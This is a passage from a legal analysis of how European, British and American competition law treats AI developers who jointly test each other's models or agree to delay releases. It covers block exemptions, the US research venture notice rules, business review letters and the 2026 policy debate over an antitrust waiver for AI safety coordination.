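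Whether C and D qualify also depends on how the market is defined. Suppose customers spent €20 billion on general-purpose AI models last year, of which C received €3 billion and D €1.6 billion, giving them the 23% share. Now suppose a court decides that models for writing software form a separate market worth €5 billion, in which C sold €1.2 billion and D €400 million. Their share of that market is 32%, so they lose the exemption. A and B, who together sold €10 billion, would qualify only if the market were worth at least €40 billion, so they would have to persuade the court to include many products that are not general-purpose AI models.

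A and B might do better to argue about which products their research would improve or replace. The share limit applies only to companies that compete in those products, or could realistically compete in them within three years. If A and B are developing a general method for detecting deception, they could say that it would replace existing testing tools, which neither of them sells. They would then not count as competitors under this rule, and no share limit would apply. A rival would answer that the method improves the AI models themselves, which puts A and B back at 50%. The rival's argument seems stronger when the project consists of testing two named models.

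The limit rests on the assumption that, below a certain level of market power, the benefits of joint research generally outweigh the harm to competition. That is reasonable for most products, but the benefits of joint safety testing also tend to grow with market share, because a flaw in a widely used model affects more people. Dangerous capabilities are also likely to appear first in the most capable models, whose developers tend to have high sales. As a result, the developers whose safety testing is most important are the least likely to qualify for the exemption.

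This is only a tendency, because the limit is based on past sales, not capability. A new company with a very capable model and no customers has a market share of zero. C could test that company's model under the exemption, although the two might learn more commercially sensitive information about each other than A and B would from testing models already on sale.

AI Central reports that ICLE, a law and economics research centre, recommended the same 25% threshold for research collaboration to the American agencies in May 2026. It would have the same drawback if applied to the leading AI developers.

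### What A and B can argue without the exemption

A and B's testing is not presumed unlawful just because it falls outside the exemption, but they have to assess it individually, starting with whether it restricts competition.

According to the guidelines, research agreements that do not involve joint commercial exploitation rarely restrict competition, and are likely to do so only if they reduce competition in innovation. Agreements between companies that could not carry out the project alone are also generally safe, unless less restrictive terms would have been enough. The guidelines give limited technical ability as an example of why a company might need a partner. A's reason is different but at least as good, because it cannot test B's unreleased model without B's permission.

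The guidelines also say that harm is more likely when companies combine independent research projects that are close to launch, as A's and B's would be. Testing two models is very different from merging the projects that produced them. But if B saw how far ahead A was and abandoned its own model, a rival would cite that as an effect of the testing.

Sensitive information that A and B share is treated like the agreement itself if the exchange is objectively necessary for the testing and proportionate to it. An exchange is not objectively necessary merely because the testing would be harder or less profitable without it.

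If the testing does restrict competition, A and B must prove all four conditions of Article 101(3). Their size makes this harder, because the guidelines say that companies with more market power are less likely to pass enough of the benefits on to customers. A and B would probably still have a good defence if they kept the project narrow, but they would be less certain of it than C and D.

### A promise to delay release

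An agreement loses the exemption entirely, whatever the parties' market share, if it contains a "hardcore restriction". These restrictions include fixing prices, limiting output or sales, and restricting a party's research in unrelated fields. Less serious clauses, such as a promise not to challenge the other party's patents after the project ends, are not exempt themselves, but the rest of the agreement remains exempt if they can be separated from it.

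Suppose C and D promise that if either model fails a test, its developer will not release it until both companies are satisfied. This looks like a limit on output or sales, since the developer can't sell the model while it waits. The regulation bans such limits, with four exceptions for things like production targets and temporary promises not to compete. All four exceptions apply only to companies that exploit their results jointly, which C and D do not do.

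C and D could argue that a short delay changes when customers get the model rather than how many get it, and that lost sales of an unsafe model should not count as lost output. A court might have some sympathy for this, but the guidelines list preventing or delaying a product's market entry as an example of how companies might use a research agreement to disguise a cartel. C and D would be unwise to rely on the argument, because if it failed they would lose the exemption for the testing as well as the delay. They would then have to defend the delay under Article 101(3), and under the guidelines hardcore restrictions are unlikely to be indispensable.

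The regulation treats a promise to pause *training* slightly differently. Limiting a party's research in the same field is a hardcore restriction if the limit applies after the joint project has ended, but not while the project is under way. C and D could perhaps agree to leave the tested models unchanged for 21 days, which would also make the results easier to interpret. A promise to stay paused after the testing would be a hardcore restriction. They might try to avoid this by defining the project to last until every problem is fixed, but an open-ended pause would also delay the release and so raise the output problem again.

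The guidelines cite a cartel between five car manufacturers, which the Commission condemned in July 2021, as an example of research cooperation that went wrong. The companies were ostensibly developing components for a system to clean exhaust emissions, but they also agreed not to make it work better than the law required. AI developers would make a comparable mistake if they agreed on a safety standard and promised not to exceed it.

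In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts similarly distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination meant to limit output or protect established companies. He thinks Article 101 may allow carefully structured discussions of common safety standards, provided they do not stop other companies from entering the market or expanding.

### The opposition procedure

The 1985 research regulation included a six-month procedure, which lawyers called an opposition procedure, as a middle course between a block exemption and individual approval. Companies could use it if their agreement met the regulation's basic conditions but contained a restriction that the regulation neither allowed nor prohibited. The Commission later considered extending the procedure to all agreements.

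C and D might have used it for a clause restricting dangerous test results to safety work. It would not have helped A and B, because companies above the market share limit needed an individual decision, according to the regulation's preamble as reproduced in the legal database Lexploria. In making that decision, the Commission would consider world competition and the particular circumstances of high-technology manufacturing.

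Britain's *Competition Act 1998*, as originally enacted, allowed block exemptions to include a similar procedure. A notified agreement counted as exempt from the end of the notice period unless the competition authority objected in writing before then, so companies that wanted to be sure their agreement was exempt had to wait until the period ended.

A legislature could choose a much shorter period than six months. With a limit of five working days, two developers could notify the authority on a Monday and start testing the following Monday with a definite answer. The authority would know about the testing and could stop an obviously bad plan without having to write a decision on every harmless one.

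If the authority stays silent, the parties get their exemption even if nobody read the file. An authority that worries about this can object whenever it is short of time, but that turns the procedure into prior approval. Five days would be enough to check whether the parties had promised to delay a launch or planned to exchange prices, but not to define the market or investigate how the testing might affect smaller rivals.

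### The United Kingdom's version

*The Competition Act 1998 (Research and Development Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2022* replaced the European rules that the UK had inherited. The order also covers technical testing, limits competitors to a combined market share of 25%, and treats limits on output as grounds for losing the exemption. But it defines a research agreement to include joint research in general, without requiring a contract product, so an agreement to evaluate finished models fits more easily. The share limit still refers to contract products, however, and it is unclear how a court would apply it to pure testing.

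The order is stricter about companies that compete to create an entirely new kind of product or pursue the same broad research aim. When they make the agreement, there must be at least three comparable rival projects, or outsiders able to start one. Two developers working on the same general problem in AI safety might therefore have to count rival projects as well as measure their own sales.

British companies do not have to notify anyone, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can ask in writing for information about an agreement. The companies normally have ten working days to answer, and the CMA can cancel the exemption if they fail to do so without a reasonable excuse. Companies therefore have a reason to keep good records, but the CMA first has to suspect that there is something to ask about.

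### Should there be a block exemption for AI safety?

A block exemption written for AI safety could fix most of these problems. It could state that testing a rival's finished model counts as research and development, drop the 25% market-share limit, and let developers restrict the use of dangerous results. In return, it could forbid them to exchange prices, launch dates and training plans, and leave any promise to delay a release outside the exemption.

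The main advantage of a block exemption would be speed. The researcher in Just Security's example could call her counterpart at once, as long as the call stayed within published rules that her company's lawyers had already explained to her. Any system that requires a filing for each contact is slower, even if the filing is short. The exemption would also bind national courts, unlike a guidance letter.

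Developers would decide for themselves whether their testing qualified for the exemption, and they would have an interest in concluding that it did. How reliably they judged this would depend largely on how the Commission worded the conditions. A condition such as "no exchange of launch dates" is easy to follow, but a tester could still infer the date from the state of the model. A condition allowing "only information necessary for the test" covers that problem better, but lawyers could disagree in good faith about what it allows. A company that misjudged the condition would discover its mistake in court, and a cautious company might not use the exemption at all.

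Dropping the share limit would also remove the main protection for smaller rivals. The Commission could instead require that enough independent competitors remain outside the agreement. *The Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026* (2026) takes a similar approach to technology licences in the UK. Competitors whose combined share of a technology market exceeds 20% can still qualify if at least three independent competing technologies exist, though they must also stay within 20% of the market for the resulting products. A and B could meet a similar requirement if there were three other strong developers, but not if all the leading developers joined the same testing programme, as many people concerned about safety would like them to.

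The rules would also become outdated quickly. The present regulation runs until the middle of 2035, and the Commission adopted it two years before OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. A list of approved tests from 2023 would already look incomplete. The Commission could let an AI exemption expire after three years and give existing agreements a transition period, like the two-year one it allowed in 2023. Conditions on what testers may see would probably stay useful longer than a list of the dangers they may look for.

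The Commission may not have the power to do all this alone. The Council has authorised it to exempt agreements on research and development "up to the stage of industrial application". Tests of unreleased models seem to fall within that wording, but it is less clear that tests of models already on sale do. A promise to delay a release is hard to describe as research, and the Commission would probably need new authority from the Council to exempt it.

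The political signals are mixed. In September 2026 the Commission's president said she would invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*. That same month the EU's competition chief said that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to the headline of Perlman (2026), *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. An official who holds that view is unlikely to be eager to exempt the largest developers.

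The Commission based the 2023 regulation partly on how the previous one had worked, but it has very few examples of joint safety testing to learn from. An exemption that required no notice would give it few more, unless developers published what they did or had to report it afterwards.

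## The US research venture law: notice within 90 days after signing

Since 1984, American companies that do research together have been able to notify the government after signing their agreement and, in return, pay less if they lose a lawsuit over it. The law originally covered only joint research. In 1993 Congress extended it to joint production and renamed it the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. In 2004 Congress added organisations that write technical standards.

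The Act affects how a court judges a venture in an antitrust case, who pays the lawyers and how much a successful claimant can collect. It is not an exemption, because a venture can meet all its requirements and still lose the case.

### Which ventures qualify

The Act defines a joint venture as "any group of activities" by two or more persons for certain research or production purposes, including experimentation, the systematic study of observable facts, and the exchange and analysis of research information. A and B's testing fits easily, since running tests on a model is a systematic study of how it behaves. Unlike the European block exemption, the Act does not require the tested product to come out of the joint work. It also has no market-share limit, so A and B, with half the market between them, qualify on the same terms as two start-ups.

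Some activities do not count as part of a joint venture, even if the companies write them into the same contract. The exclusions that matter most to AI developers are:

- exchanging information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the venture reasonably requires it
- restricting the production or sale of the parties' own products
- restricting a party's other research, unless this is reasonably required to stop someone misappropriating the venture's results or the secrets that a party contributed
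- dividing up a market.

A's testers may therefore learn that B's model is nearly finished if they cannot test it without finding out. The Act would not cover sharing B's sales forecasts. A clause that limits the use of dangerous test results to safety work is also more likely to be allowed than in Europe, because the Act does not require the parties to give each other full use of the results. They would probably have to show that the venture reasonably required the limit, which should not be hard if the results include instructions for making a nerve agent.

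If a venture includes an excluded activity, only that activity loses the Act's protection, whereas a hardcore restriction in Europe removes the exemption for the whole agreement. If A and B tested each other's models and also exchanged price lists, the testing would still qualify for protection.

### What is automatic, and what a notice adds

Every qualifying venture gets two benefits without notifying anyone. First, courts must apply the rule of reason to making and performing a contract to carry out the venture, under both federal antitrust law and similar state laws. Courts would most likely apply that rule to joint testing anyway, so this benefit removes a fairly small risk.

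The Act's other automatic benefit is that a winning defendant can recover its legal costs if the claim, or the way the claimant ran the case, was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. Ordinarily, a claimant that loses an antitrust case does not have to pay the defendant's costs. The exception might discourage a rival from suing merely to cause trouble, but a rival with a respectable argument that fails would still pay nothing towards A and B's defence.

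The third benefit of notifying is that a successful claimant recovers only its actual damages, plus interest and legal costs. For A and B, this cuts the exposure from $300 million to $100 million. Interest normally runs from the date of the injury, so at a rate of 4%, a judgment three years later would add roughly $12 million. If A and B thought they had a 2% chance of losing, notifying would cut their expected damages from $6 million to a little over $2 million.

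The limit also applies to suits for money that a state attorney general brings on behalf of residents, and to damages under state antitrust laws. In this respect it gives more protection than a reassuring statement from a federal agency. But the Justice Department, the FTC and the rival can still sue to stop the testing.

### The 90 days and the 30 days

Any party can file on the venture's behalf within 90 days after the parties sign a written agreement to form it. The Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* explains what to send. For a research venture, the parties send the Department and the FTC a letter with their names and addresses and the venture's nature and objectives, along with a draft of the public announcement. They do not have to analyse their market or wait for approval.

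The agencies then have 30 days to publish the announcement in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The announcement names the parties and describes their planned work in general terms, and the rest of the filing stays confidential. The limit on damages takes effect on the day of publication, or at the end of the 30 days if publication is late.

The Act's protection depends on when the rival files its claim, regardless of when the testing took place. The Act is therefore a form of retroactive clearance, but only for the amount of damages, and no official has to decide that the testing was lawful. Suppose A and B sign their agreement on 1 March and test until 21 March. They have until 30 May to file their notice. The table shows what the rival could recover on a proven loss of $100 million, excluding interest and costs.

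| A and B file | Announcement appears | Rival sues | Rival can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 15 March | 1 April | $100 million |
| 30 May | 20 June | 10 June | $300 million |
| 30 May | 20 June | 1 July | $100 million |
| 30 May | 1 September | 1 July | $100 million |
| 15 June (late) | 1 July | 1 August | probably $300 million |
| Never | Never | Any date | $300 million |

A late notice could therefore cost A and B $200 million. The Act does not provide for accepting an original notice after the 90 days, and no reported case seems to settle what legal effect a late one would have. A and B could perhaps sign a new agreement and file notice of it on time, but a court might apply the lower damages only to tests they ran under that agreement.

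Even if A and B file on time, a rival can sue for treble damages for a period after signing. That period lasts about 120 days if they file on the last day and publication is slow, but at most 30 days if they file on the day they sign. A rival that first learns of the testing from the Federal Register is too late to sue for treble damages. The main reason to wait would be secrecy, since the announcement reveals that two competitors are working together. But its wording can be vague enough to reveal nothing about an unreleased model.

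A venture that gains or loses a member must report the change within 90 days to keep its protection. It is unclear whether failing to report one new member removes the protection for every member or only for the new one.

### Who files

The Attorney General had to send Congress an annual list of notified ventures for only six years from June 1993, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of joint venture*. No official count seems to have replaced those lists, so it is hard to know how many ventures use the Act today. Defence contractors still use it. For example, the Information Warfare Research Project Consortium reported membership changes in January 2026, according to the Department of Justice.

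At least two AI groups have filed as well. MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its benchmarks of AI hardware and software, filed its original notice on 15 September 2020, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020). It has regularly reported membership changes since. In August 2025 it reported 23 new members, 15 of them individuals, and one departure, and the Department of Justice published the filing 13 days later. Govly's *Notice of MLCommons Association Membership Changes* (2026) lists a further update in March 2026. The other group, the AI Infrastructure Alliance, filed in January 2022. Neither filing concerns frontier developers testing each other's unreleased models, but MLCommons shows that a large AI consortium with changing membership can keep its notifications up to date.

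The agencies often miss their own deadline. The Department of Justice took 64 days to publish the AI Infrastructure Alliance's notice. It should have published an update that MLCommons filed on 2 December 2024 by about New Year, but did not do so until March 2025. It took 104 days to publish a notice from one defence consortium, the National Armaments Consortium, and 132 days to publish one from another, the Defense Industrial Based Consortium. A government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 probably explains part of those last two delays. The delays should not have harmed the ventures, because the limit on damages still dates from the end of the 30 days. But they suggest that requiring companies to wait for the agencies to act would work badly for a three-week test.

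### Does the Act suit safety research?

Felstead thinks the Act already covers much joint safety work, including designing tests together and exchanging benchmarks. He considers the Act a good base for reform because it is familiar and leaves the agencies free to pursue real abuses. Schnabel and Crane, who wrote the Just Security article, disagree with him about its usefulness. They argue that the notification process will generally not be available because fast-moving research often does not suit formal contracts.

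The text of the Act supports both views, because the benefits depend on how formal the cooperation is. A researcher's call to a competitor about a flaw in both companies' models may well count as a joint venture, since the definition covers exchanges of research information and does not require a contract. That would be enough for the fee rule. But the guarantee of the rule of reason applies only to making or performing a contract, as Felstead points out, and the limit on damages requires a notice, for which the parties need a written agreement. A few emails agreeing to compare results might count as a written agreement, but a company lawyer would be reluctant to risk $200 million on that.

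Schnabel and Crane are right about the spontaneous call, but their argument is less convincing if the companies sign an agreement beforehand. The developers could sign one agreement covering tests of each other's models and exchanges of findings about dangerous capabilities, and notify the agencies once. A call between researchers eight months later would then be part of a venture the agencies already knew about, and the researchers would not have to file anything when they made it. If the call led to a lawsuit, the rival could recover only its actual damages.

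The Frontier Model Forum's members signed a similar agreement, on information sharing, in March 2025. If that agreement created a joint venture under the Act, the 90-day notice period ended in late June 2025. Members that missed that deadline would probably need a new agreement to get the lower damages, and the new agreement could also cover joint testing.

An umbrella notice would have to be drafted carefully, because the limit on damages covers only conduct within the notice's scope. A notice about jailbreaks might not cover a later test for deception, and a notice about "AI safety" in general would lead to arguments over what that means. The parties can avoid some of these problems by keeping the public announcement short and putting a fuller description in the confidential filing, which the Department of Justice allows. They can also file additional notices when their plans change.

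A more serious weakness is that an umbrella agreement covers only the companies that have signed it. Our researcher may need to call a start-up that has never heard of it. The start-up could sign a short form and talk the same afternoon, since the venture would have 90 days to report the new member. But someone at the start-up with the authority to sign would still have to read the form, and the larger company would have to tell its researchers in advance what they may discuss. An umbrella agreement would resolve most of the objection about paperwork, but it would help less at companies with no lawyers to spare.

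Congress could remove the remaining difficulty by dropping the requirement of a written agreement, as it has for standards organisations, whose 90 days start when they begin work on a standard. A similar rule for safety research would let the two researchers talk first and give their companies 90 days to report it. But without a dated contract, the companies and a later court might disagree about when an informal exchange began.

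### Could it cover coordinated delay?

The Act does not currently cover promises to postpone a release or pause training, because it excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a party's own product or its research. Companies can restrict one another's outside research to protect secrets, but there is no equivalent exception for safety. Holland & Knight therefore describes the Act as giving only partial protection to companies that want to slow down together.

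In a plan published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a model showing a certain dangerous capability should have to pass agreed safety checks before its developer continued to develop or release it. Under the Act, several developers could design those checks together and run them on each other's models, but the Act would not cover their promise to wait until a model passed. If a business customer then proved that an unlawful delay had cost it $10 million, it could collect $30 million, even if the developers had given notice of the testing on the first day.

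The Act restricts standards organisations slightly less. Its exclusions for standards work cover pricing, market division and unnecessary exchanges of commercial information, but do not mention limits on output. An organisation could therefore publish a standard for when a model is safe to release, test models against it, and still qualify for lower damages. Felstead suggests exploring whether an auditor shared by several developers might qualify. It would need open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, which a group of six large companies would struggle to offer. The protection covers only the organisation, so developers that agreed among themselves to follow the standard would not be protected.

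Felstead mainly proposes amending the Act to cover safety pauses. He would allow restrictions on output if they were demonstrably linked to reducing a risk and the companies had agreed on them through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". Specific events, such as the discovery of a new vulnerability or a dangerous capability, would trigger a pause.

If Congress only removed the exclusion, courts could not apply the per se rule to a pause, and developers who filed a notice would owe only actual damages if they lost. They could still lose, because the court would judge the pause by "all relevant factors affecting competition", and under *Professional Engineers* public safety is not one of them. A pause that prevented a disaster but reduced competition might well fail the test. Congress would also have to tell courts to weigh safety, or exempt such pauses. It would probably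 want to change the deadline too, since a 60-day pause could end 30 days before the notice was due.

Joint testing is easier to defend politically than joint pauses. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in the autumn of 2026 that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. That objection is weak against the research venture law, which still makes companies pay for harm they do to competition, but it would be stronger against an amendment that let the largest developers agree on when to release their models.

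## Asking US authorities first: business review letters and advisory opinions

A notice under the research venture law limits the damages developers may have to pay, but the government does not reply to it, so Developers A and B would still not know whether the government objected to their testing. To find out, they can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the conduct they describe, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. The agencies decide between themselves which will handle a request.

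Nobody has to ask. A and B can lawfully start without a letter if their testing complies with the law.

### What A and B would have to submit

A federal regulation, the Department of Justice's *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, sets out the procedure for business review letters. Companies apply in writing and must disclose everything relevant, including any oral side agreements. The Department can ask for more information, make its own inquiries or refuse to consider the request. Its letter covers only the companies that joined in the request, so a developer that entered the testing programme later would need its own letter.

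Many requests concern joint ventures or information exchanges, and the Department of Justice found that companies seldom sent enough material with those requests. Its *What Is A Business Review?* therefore lists what to send for a faster answer. For an information exchange, the list includes the market shares of competitors outside the exchange, the ten largest customers, the safeguards against disclosing company-specific information, and a sample of everything the companies will exchange. For a joint venture, it includes the participants' business plans from the previous two years for anything the venture will offer.

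The request for a sample is awkward for safety testing. If A and B expect to exchange prompts that get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, they would have to send an example to the Department's antitrust lawyers, and the Department normally makes such submissions public later. It would presumably accept a harmless substitute or agree to keep the sample secret, but A and B would need to settle that before sending anything.

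Under 16 CFR Part 1, the FTC's commissioners can answer questions that are new and substantial or of significant public interest, and joint safety testing seems to be both. In practice, FTC staff write most of the advisory opinions, even when a company has asked the commissioners for one. The FTC says many of the opinions concern health care. Companies have largely underused the procedure, according to an article summarised by CentroCompetencia.

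An FTC advisory opinion may not suit A and B either. The FTC's *Guidance From the Bureau of Competition* says the procedure works best when the answer is unlikely to depend on market power. Staff don't do extensive market analysis for an opinion, and they can't compel other companies to give them information. A and B have half the market between them, so market power is likely to be the main question. Staff might still be able to tell them that their testing is not illegal per se, but that was probably not a major concern for A and B.

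### Why the testing must not have begun

Both agencies consider only proposed conduct. If the conduct has already begun and raises competition concerns, FTC staff will refuse the request and may open an investigation. This rule is probably meant to make companies ask early, because many would otherwise wait until someone complained.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore can't get an opinion on their 2025 exercise, and the Frontier Model Forum's members can't get one on the information they have shared since March 2025. They could ask about something new, such as tests of unreleased models, if they explained how it differed from what they already do. Their plan would have to be specific, because the FTC does not answer hypothetical questions.

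While companies wait for a reply, the FTC accepts work that is reasonably necessary to organise a project, as long as they do not yet adopt the restriction they are asking about. A and B could probably choose their tests, write the software and decide which staff to keep away from the results. They would have to wait for the reply before giving each other access to unreleased models.

### Two months or more for a three-week test

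The Department of Justice tries to answer within 60 to 90 days if the companies send everything on its list, but it describes these as "targets, not deadlines". The FTC has issued some opinions within weeks, though several months is more typical. If A and B sent the Department a complete request on 1 March, they could hope for an answer between 30 April and 30 May, whereas they could have finished testing on 21 March if they hadn't made the request.

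Like the European guidance letters, an American letter makes more sense for a standing programme than for a single test. A and B would have to keep to the description in their request, because the FTC warns that an opinion will probably stop applying if the facts turn out to be materially different. Safety testing changes quickly, so they might need a new letter every year or two. They would do well to describe in detail the limits on what testers may see, and to describe the tests in general terms.

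Asking also brings publicity. The Department of Justice makes the request and its reply public as soon as it has answered the companies, and the supporting material within 30 days after that. A company can ask it to withhold particular documents for a set time but has to show good cause. A research venture notice reveals much less. But a published letter would show other developers which safeguards the Department had found acceptable, so they might not need to request letters of their own.

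An unfavourable answer would also be public, and a rival's lawyers would quote it. A and B could withdraw their request to the Department at any time before it answers, but the Department could keep their documents and use them for any governmental purpose. The FTC generally won't let a company withdraw a request merely because it expects an unfavourable answer.

### What a favourable letter leaves open

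In a business review letter, the Department of Justice states only what it intends on the date of the letter, and it remains free to sue later. However, it says it has never brought a criminal case against companies that had disclosed everything and been told that it did not intend to act. An opinion from the FTC's commissioners offers firmer protection. If they change their minds, the FTC will not proceed against a company for what it did in good faith, as long as the company presented the facts fully and stopped promptly when told. FTC staff opinions do not include that promise.

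None of these documents binds a court, a state attorney general or a private claimant, so the rival could still sue A and B for treble damages. A letter might make the rival less likely to win because, according to Mondaq, courts can treat the agencies' views as persuasive.

The earlier example of a 2% chance of losing gives a rough idea of what a letter is worth. Without a letter or a research venture notice, A and B's expected damages are $6 million. Suppose a favourable letter halves the rival's chance of winning. Ignoring interest and legal costs, expected damages are then:

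- $3 million with the letter alone
- $2 million with the notice alone
- $1 million with both.

The letter would be worth more than the notice only if it cut the rival's chance by more than two-thirds, and A and B can file the notice without waiting for anyone. So the notice is probably the better first step against a private suit. A letter is mainly useful to a company that fears government action, or whose lawyers won't approve the testing without an official statement.

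### A letter in five days

The agencies have worked much faster at least once. On 24 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised to resolve requests about public health projects within seven calendar days. They had said such reviews generally took "several months", according to the American Health Law Association. The Department of Justice explained that the seven days began only when the agencies had all the information they needed. Arnold & Porter (2020) therefore thought companies were unlikely to get an answer within seven days of first contacting the agencies, which often ask for more information.

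Five distributors of medical supplies got an answer in five days. In McKesson's *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* (2020), a five-page letter dated 30 March, McKesson, Cardinal Health, Owens & Minor, Medline and Henry Schein asked to cooperate on finding, importing and distributing masks, gowns and gloves. Delrahim (2020), who then led the Justice Department's antitrust division, replied on 4 April that the Department did not intend to challenge the plan. His statement applied for one year.

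The distributors had already started some of the work. Delrahim acknowledged that the Department does not usually review ongoing conduct, but made an exception because of the national emergency. He called the fast procedure "necessarily less thorough" than an ordinary review. The distributors had promised to give sensitive information only to the government agency that asked for it, not to use the project to raise prices or reduce output, and to stop cooperating when the shortages ended.

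A and B are unlikely to be reviewed as quickly. Federal agencies had asked the distributors for help and were directing most of the work, and Delrahim's lawyers regularly attended the meetings, so the Department already knew a great deal about the project when the request arrived. The distributors were also trying to increase the supply of a scarce product, which is easy to defend under competition law. Testing a model does not increase supply, and an agreement to delay one reduces it.

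The letter is still useful to AI developers because Delrahim explained in it when private companies share the federal government's immunity from antitrust law. Courts have extended the immunity to companies when an agreement with a federal agency, or a clearly defined federal policy, compels their cooperation and an agency supervises it. The immunity would also help against private claimants, because it is a defence that courts recognise and not just a statement of the Department's intentions. AI Central reports that the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models. If the Institute required A and B to take part in a joint test and supervised their work, they might qualify for immunity. They probably would not qualify if they designed the test themselves and invited an official to watch.

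Delrahim also cited a business review letter from January 1993 that resembles joint safety testing more closely than his own letter does. The federal health department had asked for a working group to help it develop tests for smokeless tobacco. The Justice Department thought the group was unlikely to harm competition and would produce a standardised test that did not yet exist. The 1993 letter is encouraging for AI developers that want to design tests together, though designing a test is less sensitive than running it on a rival's unreleased product.

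### The missing guidelines

Companies need individual letters less when the agencies publish good general guidance. For 24 years, companies could use the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), which included two "safety zones". Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agencies would not challenge a collaboration if the participants together had no more than 20% of each affected market. They would also not challenge a research collaboration if at least three other independent groups had the means and incentive to do comparable research.

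A and B are far above 20%. They might have qualified for the research zone if three other developers could do similar work, but it is debatable whether testing a rival's finished model is research that outsiders could replicate. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se, so the guidelines would have been little help with coordinated delay.

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They argued that the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissented. Mondaq reports that the agencies offered no replacement and encouraged businesses to consult the statutes and case law.

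On 23 February 2026 the agencies began a public inquiry into new guidance, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The FTC asked which topics and technologies the guidance should address, and gave algorithmic pricing, data sharing and joint licensing as examples, but did not mention AI safety. Comments were due by 24 April, but AI Central says the period closed in May, so the agencies may have extended it.

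ICLE's proposal of a 25% threshold for research, slightly more generous than the old 20% zone, seems to be the comment most directly relevant to safety work.

The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the Department was considering guidance specifically on AI safety and alluded to a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats. Neither the general guidelines nor the AI guidance appears to have come out by mid-November, when antitrust experts were still asking for guidance.

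If new guidance stated that competitors may tell each other about jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, the researcher Just Security describes could call her counterpart without filing anything or waiting. The guidance would not bind private claimants, but neither did the old guidelines.

### Amodei's request for a waiver

The debate over an exemption became much more prominent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a three-step plan for slowing AI development. Under the plan, each developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek wider international coordination. Amodei wrote that parts of the second step were "legally challenging, and will require government support".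 Holland & Knight quote a footnote in which he specified "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request to let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. The request was mainly about coordinated delay. The part of the plan most like joint testing was the use of outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to on its own without waiting for a waiver.

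Current and former officials were unenthusiastic. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, answered on 14 September that existing laws covered dangerous products and had no exemption for AI. Ferguson made his remark about moat-digging the next day. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Woodward suggested that existing law could allow coordination on safety and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, his predecessor under Biden, argued that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make their products safe.

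These answers are more convincing about testing than about delay. Kanter and Woodward are probably right that most technical cooperation on safety is already lawful. But Amodei wanted competitors to be able to agree to limit their progress, and none of the four said they could.

Kanter and Amodei disagree mainly about whether developers need to coordinate at all. If they don't, they don't need permission to do so. Any company can slow down alone without breaking section 1. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this by postponing the main training run for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei argues that coordination would let developers take this time without giving up a commercial advantage. That seems right for a delay of a year, which few companies would accept while their rivals carried on. One company's delay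 of six weeks or so is little evidence about whether developers need to coordinate.

Some critics question the motive for requesting an exemption as well as the need for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the plan would create a cartel and help established companies at the expense of new ones. Amodei has a commercial interest in the outcome. That doesn't show that his argument about competitive pressure is wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone other than the developers decide how long a delay lasts and whom it covers.

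Amodei wrote in the same essay that regulating every American frontier developer would be the most effective way to slow down. He developed this idea on 30 November, when, according to Mynavi News, he proposed five principles for legislation, including a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. An antitrust exemption is not among the five. If a statute imposed the same wait on every developer, they would not need to agree on the delay with each other, so they would not need an exemption for it.

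### The White House accord of 29 September

Under a White House accord of 29 September 2026, AI companies meet to discuss safety standards. The accord can't exempt them from antitrust law by itself, because an exemption needs a basis in statute, as some of the pandemic measures had. An agreement to attend meetings also wouldn't normally meet the conditions for sharing the government's immunity, because a federal agency would have to compel and supervise the particular cooperation that a rival complained about.

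Companies at these meetings have some protection when they lobby. Delrahim's letter describes the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, under which competitors may jointly ask the government to act even if the result would reduce competition. So A and B could together urge the White House to require a 30-day safety review before every launch. If the White House declined and they agreed to wait 30 days anyway, the doctrine would not cover their agreement.

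The accord could help indirectly. A request for a business review letter would be more persuasive if the government had asked for the cooperation, as it did in 2020. If officials attended the meetings, the Justice Department might also have fewer questions.

### What the Chamber's experts preferred

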